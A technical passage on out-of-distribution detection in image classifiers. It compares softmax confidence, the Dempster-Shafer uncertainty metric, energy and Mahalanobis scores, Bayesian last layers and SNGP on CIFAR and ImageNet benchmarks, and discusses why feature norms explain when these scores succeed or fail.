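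PreLoad learns the weights w_j from a separate set of 300,000 outlier images, which it labels as the extra class. The table compares it with a plain network and with a network whose extra class has an ordinary linear logit and is trained on the same outliers. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures show the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

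| OOD inputs | Plain network | Linear extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scaled by 10,000 | 100% | 20% ± 20% | 0% |
| Noise moved 10,000 units | 99.7% | 40% ± 24.5% | 0% |
| Average of six ordinary OOD sets | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The linear extra class's large errors over five runs are consistent with complete failure in one run on the first test and two runs on the second. PreLoad did not fail in any run. The two did about equally well on the ordinary OOD sets, so the improvement there comes from the outlier images, not the squared features. On the harder test of telling CIFAR-10 images from familiar CIFAR-100 images, PreLoad accepted 80.5% of the OOD images and the plain network 79.2%. Training PreLoad from scratch lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.3% to 71.9%, although fine-tuning an existing network kept it at 76.8%.

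### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network and replace the single weight vector of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors. Their theorems cover two classes, where one logit is enough. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, averaging the prediction over them approximately replaces the logit μ·h with

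z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh).

SNGP's variance correction has the same form. Along a ray, the numerator and denominator both grow linearly, so z levels off. Theorem 2.4 bounds |z| far along the ray by ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. Confidence therefore stays below 1. The correction never changes the sign of the logit, so the predicted classes stay the same.

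The limit can be far from 1/2. The table shows the confidence for a single feature h = α whose weight has a mean of 2.

| α | No variance | Variance 1 | Variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.954 | 0.654 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.654 |

More variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence close to the data. Confidence still rises with α in every column, so the bound alone does not make the far inputs detectable. To be detectable, the far inputs must have features in directions where the weights are more uncertain than they are for familiar inputs.

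In most of the experiments, the Bayesian last layer made the network less confident on scaled noise. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the plain network's average confidence was 96.3% on test images and 98.9% on noise images scaled by 100. The Bayesian last layer lowered these averages to 76.4% and 50.6%, and raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. Kristiadi and colleagues set the spread of the weights partly by how uncertain the network was on unscaled noise, so the test resembled the data used for tuning.

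For more than two classes, they have experiments but no proof. On noise scaled by 2,000, the AUROC was at least 0.996 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. For MNIST it was only 0.096, and average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. Using a distribution over the weights of every layer takes more computation, but it raised the MNIST AUROC to 0.973.

Whether the Dempster-Shafer metric u avoids saturation depends on which logits go into the formula. The mean logit μ·h still grows along the ray, so u tends to 0 when computed from it. With a weight variance of 1, the corrected logit in the table levels off at 3.19. If that logit is split evenly between the two classes, as 1.60 and −1.60, u levels off at 0.28.

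## Do logit-based scores detect out-of-distribution images better than softmax confidence?

For networks trained on CIFAR, the Dempster-Shafer metric usually detects far-OOD images better than softmax confidence does. On near-OOD images the gain is small, and some networks do slightly worse with the metric. The same results hold for the energy score, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the metric.

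### Two scores on the same networks

An appendix of *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* compares the two scores on four variants of Wide ResNet 28-10, a large residual image network. The variants are a plain network, one with spectral normalization, one with a Gaussian process (GP) output layer, and SNGP, which has both.

The OOD sets include SVHN, the other CIFAR set, photographs of textures, and random Gaussian noise. Each cell gives the AUROC of softmax confidence first and the AUROC of the Dempster-Shafer metric second.

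| Training set and OOD set | Plain | Spectral normalization | GP layer | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 → 0.894 | 0.893 → 0.893 | 0.903 → 0.902 | 0.905 → 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 → 0.804 | 0.793 → 0.801 | 0.797 → 0.782 | 0.798 → 0.784 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN (far) | 0.946 → 0.954 | 0.945 → 0.958 | 0.964 → 0.984 | 0.960 → 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN (far) | 0.799 → 0.841 | 0.798 → 0.832 | 0.835 → 0.887 | 0.846 → 0.894 |
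| CIFAR-10, textures (far) | 0.902 → 0.915 | 0.909 → 0.909 | 0.946 → 0.982 | 0.959 → 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10, noise (far) | 0.981 → 0.990 | 0.976 → 0.996 | 0.997 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The metric wins 18 of the 24 comparisons, ties two and loses four. All four losses are on near-OOD images, in networks with a Gaussian process layer.

One minus the AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random OOD image. For the plain CIFAR-100 network, the Dempster-Shafer metric lowers this chance from 20.1% to 15.9% on SVHN, but only from 20.5% to 19.6% on CIFAR-10. For SNGP trained on CIFAR-10, it lowers the chance from 4.0% to 1.8% on SVHN.

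The extended SNGP paper, summarizing its appendix in the main text, says that the Dempster-Shafer metric generally does better than softmax confidence, and quotes an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. That result comes from the network with only the Gaussian process layer added. The plain network scores 0.946 with softmax confidence and 0.954 with the Dempster-Shafer metric, so most of the increase from 0.946 to 0.984 comes from changing the network.

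On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, changing the score helps about as much as changing the network. Switching the plain network from softmax confidence to the Dempster-Shafer metric adds 0.042, switching to SNGP but keeping softmax confidence adds 0.047, and doing both adds 0.095. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, making both changes does worse than changing only the score. With the metric, the plain network reaches 0.804 and SNGP reaches 0.784.

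Spectral normalization has little effect on these results. With the Dempster-Shafer metric, SNGP scores 0.982 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the network with the Gaussian process output layer but no spectral normalization scores 0.984. The output layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain network.

The high AUROCs on noise do not contradict the saturation result, which concerns inputs much further from the training data.

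### Are the gains larger than the variation between training runs?

Two networks with the same design and training data still differ, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. The extended SNGP paper averages its main CIFAR results over ten runs and gives a spread for every AUROC. If the spreads in the appendix are standard deviations over ten runs, the standard error of the difference between two scores follows from

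√((s_1² + s_2²) / 10),

where s_1 and s_2 are the two spreads. For the plain network on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the spreads are 0.020 and 0.019, so the standard error is 0.009.

| Training set and OOD set | Change for plain network | Standard error | Change for SNGP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.001 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | +0.009 | 0.001 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
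| CIFAR-10, SVHN | +0.008 | 0.003 | +0.022 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | +0.042 | 0.009 | +0.048 | 0.009 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the data show no difference between the scores. All the other changes, including SNGP's drop in near-OOD performance, are more than twice their standard errors. The smallest, the plain network's gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, is also the least certain, and would be within the noise if the spreads were already standard errors.

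The formula treats the two averages as independent, although both scores come from the same trained networks. A run whose features separate SVHN poorly probably lowers both AUROCs. If so, the true uncertainty about the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Subtracting one AUROC from the other within each run would show this directly.

Comparing a logit-based score from one paper with softmax confidence from another is much less reliable than comparing the two within one paper. The plain Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 has a softmax AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN, while Zhang and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 averaged 0.907 over several far-OOD sets. That 0.039 difference reflects both the network and the choice of test images, and it is almost five times the plain network's gain from the Dempster-Shafer metric on SVHN.

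### Compared with an ensemble

The deep ensemble in the extended SNGP paper averages the predictions of ten plain networks and uses softmax confidence. The table compares the AUROC gain from replacing a single plain network with this ensemble to the gain from keeping the single network and changing its score.

| Training set and OOD set | Ten networks, softmax confidence | One network, Dempster-Shafer metric |
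|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.021 | +0.001 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | +0.019 | +0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | +0.001 | +0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | +0.013 | +0.042 |

On SVHN, changing the score helps more than training nine more networks to form an ensemble, and it adds almost no computation. The ensemble helps more on the near-OOD pairs, but Liu and colleagues found that it took 38.1 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the single network.

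The Dempster-Shafer metric could also be used with ensembles, but the appendix does not report results for that combination. With softmax confidence, an ensemble of SNGP networks had the highest near-OOD AUROCs in the main results, at 0.920 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.819 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

### Compared with distances between features

The same appendix tests two scores that use the last hidden features h instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis distance summarizes each class k by the mean μ_k of its training features and uses one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The distance from class k is

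d_k = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ^−1 (h − μ_k),

and the uncertainty score is the smallest d_k. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts d_0 from d_k, where d_0 is the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. An unusual background in an image tends to raise both distances, so the subtraction removes much of its effect.

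These are the AUROCs and spreads for the plain network:

| Training set and OOD set | Softmax confidence | Dempster-Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 ± 0.003 | 0.894 ± 0.004 | 0.891 ± 0.002 | 0.890 ± 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 ± 0.001 | 0.804 ± 0.002 | 0.780 ± 0.003 | 0.809 ± 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 ± 0.005 | 0.954 ± 0.008 | 0.959 ± 0.006 | 0.924 ± 0.011 |
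| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.841 ± 0.019 | 0.764 ± 0.020 | 0.755 ± 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 0.902 ± 0.020 | 0.915 ± 0.011 | 0.994 ± 0.001 | 0.906 ± 0.022 |

And these are the results for SNGP:

| Training set and OOD set | Softmax confidence | Dempster-Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.905 ± 0.002 | 0.903 ± 0.005 | 0.742 ± 0.011 | 0.899 ± 0.002 |
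| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.798 ± 0.001 | 0.784 ± 0.003 | 0.576 ± 0.006 | 0.804 ± 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.982 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.014 | 0.931 ± 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.846 ± 0.019 | 0.894 ± 0.020 | 0.533 ± 0.039 | 0.712 ± 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 0.959 ± 0.009 | 0.988 ± 0.004 | 0.985 ± 0.003 | 0.938 ± 0.004 |

For the plain network, the Mahalanobis distance detects textures almost perfectly, far better than logit-based or softmax scores. But on CIFAR-100 against SVHN it does worse than softmax confidence, and for SNGP it falls almost to chance. The extended SNGP paper suggests that networks with a Gaussian process layer keep more information about the background, which distorts the distance.

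The relative version recovers most of the lost performance on near-OOD images, and it has the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 for all four networks. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, its AUROC is still lower than the Dempster-Shafer metric's, by 0.086 for the plain network and 0.182 for SNGP.

The Dempster-Shafer metric is never the worst of the four scores for the plain network, so it is a safer choice than the Mahalanobis distance when the kind of OOD image is unknown. It is also simpler to use because it needs only the logits, while both distances require the training features.

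### The choice of score can change which network wins

For its main OOD results, the original SNGP paper (Liu et al., 2020) uses the Dempster-Shafer metric and reports AUPR, while the extended 2022 version uses softmax confidence and reports AUROC. The two papers rank SNGP and a ten-network deep ensemble differently on near-OOD images.

| Training set and OOD set | Ensemble, 2020 (AUPR) | SNGP, 2020 (AUPR) | Ensemble, 2022 (AUROC) | SNGP, 2022 (AUROC) |
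|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.914 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.812 | 0.846 |

SNGP beats the ensemble on all four tests in the 2020 results, but only on SVHN in the 2022 results. The score also changed between the two, but going back to the Dempster-Shafer metric would not by itself restore SNGP's lead. Liu and colleagues chose that metric partly because it worked better for distance-aware models, yet in the 2022 appendix it lowers SNGP's near-OOD AUROCs.

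The two papers also differ in other ways. AUPR and AUROC can rank detectors differently, and the 2022 version replaced an average over ten random samples of the logits with an approximate formula. The plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 72.9% in the first paper and 79.0% in the 2022 version, which suggests that the training or the test images also differed.

The 2020 AUPR on SVHN for the plain network trained on CIFAR-10 looks unusually low. It was 0.781, compared with 0.974 for the network with spectral normalization and 0.990 for SNGP. In 2022, spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the same metric by just 0.004. The plain CIFAR-100 network also had a higher AUPR on SVHN in 2020 (0.882), even though its classification task is harder. The gap of 0.209 between the plain CIFAR-10 network and SNGP therefore probably exaggerates SNGP's benefit.

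A comparison between networks has to use the same score for every network or state that each uses its best score. A shared score can favor some designs over others. IsoMax+, for example, classifies images by their distance from a learned prototype of each class. The extended SNGP paper scores it by softmax confidence but notes that a score based on the smallest distance would improve its results. Using each network's best score avoids this problem, but researchers then have to choose those scores without looking at the test images.

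On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, whether SNGP or the plain network detects out-of-distribution images better depends on which score is used for both. SNGP leads by 0.003 with softmax confidence but trails by 0.020 with the Dempster-Shafer metric.

### A benchmark of nineteen methods

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the Dempster-Shafer metric on a much wider range of networks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty, including SNGP, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning, and tested them on thirteen tasks. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for the ImageNet experiments and trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 for the CIFAR-10 experiments. Each method had five training runs, and the benchmark took about a year and a half of GPU time.

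Many of the methods output several probability vectors for each image. Mucsányi and colleagues turn these outputs into a single uncertainty score with one of fourteen formulas, which they call aggregators. Some use the largest probability or the entropy, and others measure how much the vectors differ. The Dempster-Shafer metric is one of the fourteen but fits neither group. For networks without evidence outputs, they compute it from exp(z_k), as in SNGP.

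Their OOD test differs from those above. Half of the images are ordinary ImageNet test images, and half are corrupted with changes such as blur or noise at the second of five severity levels. The corruption reduces classification accuracy by 27%, but the images still show the familiar classes. The test therefore measures how well a score detects poor image quality, and the results may not apply to photographs of new objects.

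| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis method best; Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Predicting disagreement between human annotators | Rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods; near zero for Mahalanobis |
| Detecting wrong predictions | Most methods within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC |
| Rejecting uncertain images to raise accuracy | All methods except Mahalanobis score above 0.91, and few beat the plain network |
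| Calibration | Temperature scaling and a Bayesian last layer much better than the plain network |

DDU (Mukhoti et al., 2021) combines SNGP's spectral normalization with a density over the hidden features. Its last place is surprising because it was designed to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The Mahalanobis method uses a similar density but was tuned on corrupted images of the same severity, which probably explains much of its lead.

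A method's performance at detecting corrupted images was a poor predictor of its performance on the other tasks. The ranking also does not isolate the effect of the Dempster-Shafer metric, because it uses the best aggregator for each method with several probability vectors but a single standard score for methods with one output.

Picking the best of fourteen scores can produce an apparent gain by chance. If all fourteen were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest measured AUROC would exceed the true value by 0.0085 on average. The effect is smaller for the real scores because they are correlated, but it grows with the number of scores a study tries, which makes it more important to choose among them on separate images.

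The best aggregator varied from method to method. The average entropy of the probability vectors, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, was almost always better at detecting corrupted images than disagreement between the vectors, although disagreement should in principle indicate epistemic uncertainty and therefore suit OOD detection. Average entropy was clearly better for a network with a Gaussian process layer. For Monte Carlo dropout, the disagreement scores did about as well as average entropy on lightly corrupted images but did worse than it as the corruption increased.

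One reason is that the two kinds of estimate rank images similarly. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was at least 0.78 for every method that provides both. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing a score by its results on the task rather than by what it is supposed to measure. The same advice applies to the Dempster-Shafer metric, whose name suggests that it measures ignorance.

### Do CIFAR results carry over to ImageNet?

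Mucsányi and colleagues also checked whether the combinations of methods and aggregators that do well on CIFAR-10 do well on ImageNet. They compared the rankings on the two datasets using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is the same and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.610 |
| AUROC for detecting wrong predictions | 0.515 |
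| AUROC for detecting corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty | 0.084 |

The correlation was 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen measures, and the best method also changed for nine of the thirteen. This may be partly because many methods score almost the same, so small differences reorder them. Even so, doing best on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will do best on ImageNet.

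This matters for the Dempster-Shafer results because the extended SNGP paper compares the scores only on CIFAR networks. It also trains SNGP on ImageNet, where it reports accuracy and calibration but not OOD detection.

The CIFAR results weakly suggest that the metric's gain over softmax confidence grows with the number of classes. With two classes and an average logit of zero, the two rank inputs identically, so there is no gain. With ten classes, the plain network's gain on SVHN is 0.008, and with 100 classes it is 0.042. But softmax confidence also does worse with 100 classes, which leaves more room for improvement. As a share of the wrongly ordered pairs of images, the gain rises only from 15% to 21%. Extending this trend to ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be a guess.

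The energy score and the maximum logit can also diverge more with 1,000 classes, so on ImageNet they need separate tests.

### When softmax confidence beats a logit-based score

In the network that Grathwohl and colleagues trained as a density model, softmax confidence separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN better than the log-sum-exp does, and therefore better than the Dempster-Shafer metric. So even on a far-OOD set like SVHN, whether logit-based scores do better depends on how the network was trained.

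The image-text model CLIP is another exception. Liang and colleagues compared scores using the 20 classes of one small ImageNet subset as familiar and the 10 classes of another as OOD. This is a near-OOD test because the two sets of classes are similar. Softmax confidence separated familiar from OOD images better than the maximum logit, whose values overlapped considerably between the two groups.

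LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others, was tested in a wider set of experiments. The familiar images came from all of ImageNet or from 100 of its classes, and the OOD images came from NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O, whose classes do not overlap with the familiar ones. LogitGap outperformed softmax confidence, the maximum logit and the energy score, both with CLIP used without further training and with CLIP fine-tuned on one or four images per class. It also improved on existing scores for networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy.

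If gradient descent with weight decay has driven the average logit to zero, LogitGap with all K classes ranks images exactly as the maximum logit does. Any advantage over the maximum logit must then come from keeping only the N largest logits.

Consider two images with four logits each, both averaging zero:

| Score | Image A: (6, 1, −3, −4) | Image B: (5.8, −1, −2, −2.8) | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
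| Maximum logit | 6 | 5.8 | A |
| Dempster-Shafer metric | 0.0098 | 0.0119 | A |
| LogitGap, all four logits | 8 | 7.73 | A |
| LogitGap, two largest logits | 5 | 6.8 | B |
| Softmax confidence | 0.993 | 0.998 | B |

With N = 2, LogitGap is the margin between the two largest logits, which tends to follow softmax confidence. With N = K, it follows the maximum logit. N therefore sets a compromise between the two kinds of score, and the best value can differ between networks and OOD sets. This flexibility is an advantage, but it adds a setting that competing scores do not have.

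### Familiar images in the OOD set

An OOD test set can contain images that belong to the classes the network was trained on. For a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, general photographs are supposed to be OOD, but some of them may show numbers.

Suppose a share c of the supposed OOD images are really familiar and get the same scores as other familiar images. If the detector's true AUROC is A, the measured value is

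(1 − c)A + c/2.

With c = 10%, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.905, and a perfect detector reaches only 0.95. Differences between detectors also shrink by 10%, which makes a real gain harder to see.

The effect on FPR@95 can be much larger. When OOD images count as positives, the detector has to flag 95% of the images labeled OOD. A perfect detector flags the 90% that are really OOD, but to reach 95% it must also flag half of the remaining 10%, which are familiar. A threshold low enough to do that also flags half of the ordinary familiar images, so the FPR@95 is 50%. If familiar images count as positives instead, the same detector's FPR@95 is only 9.5%.

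CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, which a CIFAR-10 network can reasonably recognize as trucks. If this one class in a hundred scored like familiar images, the measured AUROC would fall by about 0.004. That error is small, but it is larger than the 0.001 difference between softmax confidence and the Dempster-Shafer metric for the plain network on this test.

### Tuning on OOD images

A detector with adjustable settings can do well on a benchmark because someone tuned it on similar OOD images, and that advantage may not extend to other images. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis method was tuned on corruption of severity two and was the best at detecting it. At severity three, ensembles did better. At severities four and five, the Mahalanobis method did worse than the plain network, even though stronger corruption is easier to detect and every other method kept improving.

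Softmax confidence, the maximum logit, the energy score at T = 1 and the Dempster-Shafer metric have no settings, so they cannot gain from tuning in this way, though the networks themselves can. The extended SNGP paper avoided this by choosing SNGP's settings according to how well the model predicted the labels of familiar validation images. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise chose their training settings by how well each method detected its own mistakes on validation images. Liang and colleagues chose N for LogitGap using simulated outliers, so the quality of their choice depends on how closely those outliers resemble the images the classifier later receives.

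## Why do logit-based scores work on real images, and when do they fail?

Unfamiliar photographs usually activate a network's features more weakly than familiar ones do. This makes their logits smaller, so softmax confidence falls and the Dempster-Shafer metric u rises. The saturation proof instead uses inputs made by multiplying an image by a growing number, which makes its features grow without limit. Both scores can therefore detect many real OOD images and still saturate far out on a ray. They fail on unfamiliar inputs that activate the features strongly.

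### The length and direction of the features

The logit of class k is w_k·h + b_k, which is the same as

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k,

where ‖w_k‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the weight vector and the feature vector, and θ_k is the angle between them. The norm ‖h‖ measures how strongly the input activates the features, and cos θ_k measures how well their pattern matches class k.

Suppose a ten-class network has no constants b_k, and its weight vectors have length 1 and point as far from each other as possible. Then the cosine between any two of them is −1/9.

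| Feature pattern | Norm of h | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches one class | 10 | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |
| Matches one class | 5 | 5 | 0.966 | 0.061 |
| Matches one class | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.641 | 0.345 |
| Half matches one class (cosine 0.5) | 10 | 5 | 0.966 | 0.061 |
| Half matches two classes (cosine 0.5 each) | 10 | 5 (twice) | 0.496 | 0.032 |

Weaker features raise the uncertainty under both scores. In the fourth row, h points partly in directions that no weight vector uses. This halves the match, which has the same effect as halving the norm. In the last row, the scores disagree because two classes are tied.

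If the logits average zero, as they do after training with gradient descent and weight decay, and the constants are negligible, u always rises as the norm of h shrinks. This is because scaling h up changes the log-sum-exp at a rate proportional to Σ_k p_k z_k, an average of the logits that gives more weight to the larger ones and so can't be below their plain average of zero. At a norm of zero, u is 1/2 and softmax confidence is 1/K.

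### Why scaled-up inputs are a poor model of unfamiliar images

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain why softmax confidence works as well as it does, and argue that plots of two-dimensional toy data are misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training point, and the network has almost no features to extract. Increasing the brightness of a digit's pixels leaves it recognizable as a digit, and an image with bounded pixel values can be unfamiliar without being brighter than the training images.

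They describe a deep network as a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches its weights. An OOD image rarely contains the right features, and when it does, those features seldom occur in the usual combinations. In the ResNet-18 networks they trained, both ‖h‖ and the largest cosine tended to be lower for OOD images.

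One experiment tested the filter idea beyond a few foreign data sets by giving about 100 million random patterns to a network trained on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels. The five patterns with the highest confidence for each class were noisy but resembled the digits. The test relies on visual judgment, and the sample covers only about one in 2 × 10^16 of the possible patterns, but it shows which random inputs the network classifies with high confidence.

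How well these scores detect OOD inputs also depends on how the last layer's weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three digit classes, with the last layer either frozen in different arrangements or free to train, and used clothing pictures as the OOD data. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC was high only when the weight vectors were evenly spread or free to train. Ordinary training produces a nearly even spread, although related classes, such as dog breeds, keep somewhat similar weights.

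Pearce and colleagues also investigated why softmax scores sometimes fail. They compared softmax entropy with a density score from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the last hidden layer's features. For each network, they used the other four data sets as out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

| Training set | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of density score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 |
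| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 |

The paper attributes the average gain of 0.042 to two problems that the density score avoids: OOD inputs in regions of high softmax confidence, and familiar inputs that are ambiguous. It attributes the remaining 0.074 to feature overlap, where familiar and OOD inputs have the same hidden features. On this estimate, overlap is the larger problem on average but the smaller one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The 0.074 also includes any error in the fitted density, so it probably overstates the overlap.

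A network pre-trained on ImageNet did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.995 for entropy and 1.000 for the density score. Pearce and colleagues credit the more varied features that pre-training provides. But they fine-tuned this network on different data, such as satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. They also caution that their findings concern unrelated data sets with few ambiguous images, not inputs optimized to fool the network.

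### Detecting what is missing

The familiarity hypothesis, a more specific version of the filter account, holds that scores such as the maximum logit mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on cats and dogs does not need a beak detector to classify them, so a bird can stand out only because it fails to activate the detectors for features such as muzzles and whiskers.

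Counting active features gives some support for this explanation. In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features had activations above 1 for an image from those classes, compared with about six for an image from the other four.

A more direct test used photographs with outlined objects, from eight known and seven novel classes, and blurred only the object to find which features respond to it. Across 857 novel images, nearly all the variation in the maximum logit came from features that respond to an object's presence and raise the logit. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, these features activated weakly, which lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical image from a known class. Features that signal the absence of a pattern and reduce the class's logit lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features lowered it by less than 0.2.

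If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms. Blurring the objects in the familiar photographs lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance.

It also predicts that a richer set of features should improve detection. With ten CIFAR-100 classes treated as familiar, adding 80 more classes to the training data raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.757 to 0.886. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones. But almost any explanation would predict that better features help, so the blurring experiments are stronger evidence.

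### Drift towards a constant prediction

If an input activates the late layers only weakly, the network's constants largely determine its output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that this output is often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 10% for each class in CIFAR-10.

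They tested this on eight data sets of images and text, with three loss functions. To measure how far the test data had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the networks' predictions usually came to the constant one.

They then rotated or added noise to the images and examined the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the weighted sums shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller part of each feature vector lay in the directions that the next layer's weights use most. The fourth row of the table of feature patterns describes this case. Replacing the features of a late layer with zeros produced an output close to the constant prediction. The same trends appeared in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

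The accompanying theorem covers deep ReLU networks with inputs of length at most 1, which excludes the scaled-up inputs of the ray theorem. It shows that the output is small if the features at any layer fall almost entirely outside one narrow direction. The measurements support the hypothesis that OOD inputs produce such features, but the theorem does not prove it.

The constant prediction is cautious only if the classes are balanced. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, a scan that activates no features gets a softmax confidence of 0.95 for "healthy". With two logits that average zero, u would be 0.30, out of a possible 0.5. The drift also implies a higher u only if the average logit stays constant, for example at zero.

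Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier abstain. They trained it to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

### Tests on newer networks

*DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on the strongest activations, supports this account. For most feature channels, the mean, spread and maximum were higher for familiar images than for OOD images, and the maximum separated the two groups better than the mean did.

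Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that OOD images have smaller norms in general. They note that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In a modern ImageNet transformer, they found that the norms of familiar images vary greatly, both between and within classes. This variation can hide the difference between familiar and OOD images even if OOD norms are lower on average.

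Their tests of 44 ImageNet models show how much the result depends on the network. The figures are the percentage of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over five OOD sets. A random score would accept 95% of them.

| Model | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 46.5% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
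| ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 41.7% | 37.3% | 40.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, no such pre-training | 61.4% | 70.2% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 95.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 52.7% | 49.0% | 53.0% |

The last column also applies to the Dempster-Shafer metric. On average the metric is no better than softmax confidence, and for the ResNet-50 it is slightly worse than guessing at this threshold. The two ConvNeXt-B rows suggest that pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k matters a great deal. Trained networks thus often respond more weakly to OOD images, but this can't be relied on without checking the specific network.

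A small feature norm raises u, which helps it detect unfamiliar images, but it has the opposite effect on the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein found that this distance was low for images with small features, whether or not the images were familiar. This explains why it can miss plain black or single-color images, which activate the network weakly. Dividing each feature vector by its norm before computing the distance lowered the average share of accepted OOD images from 42.5% to 34.9%.

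### Unfamiliar inputs with strong features

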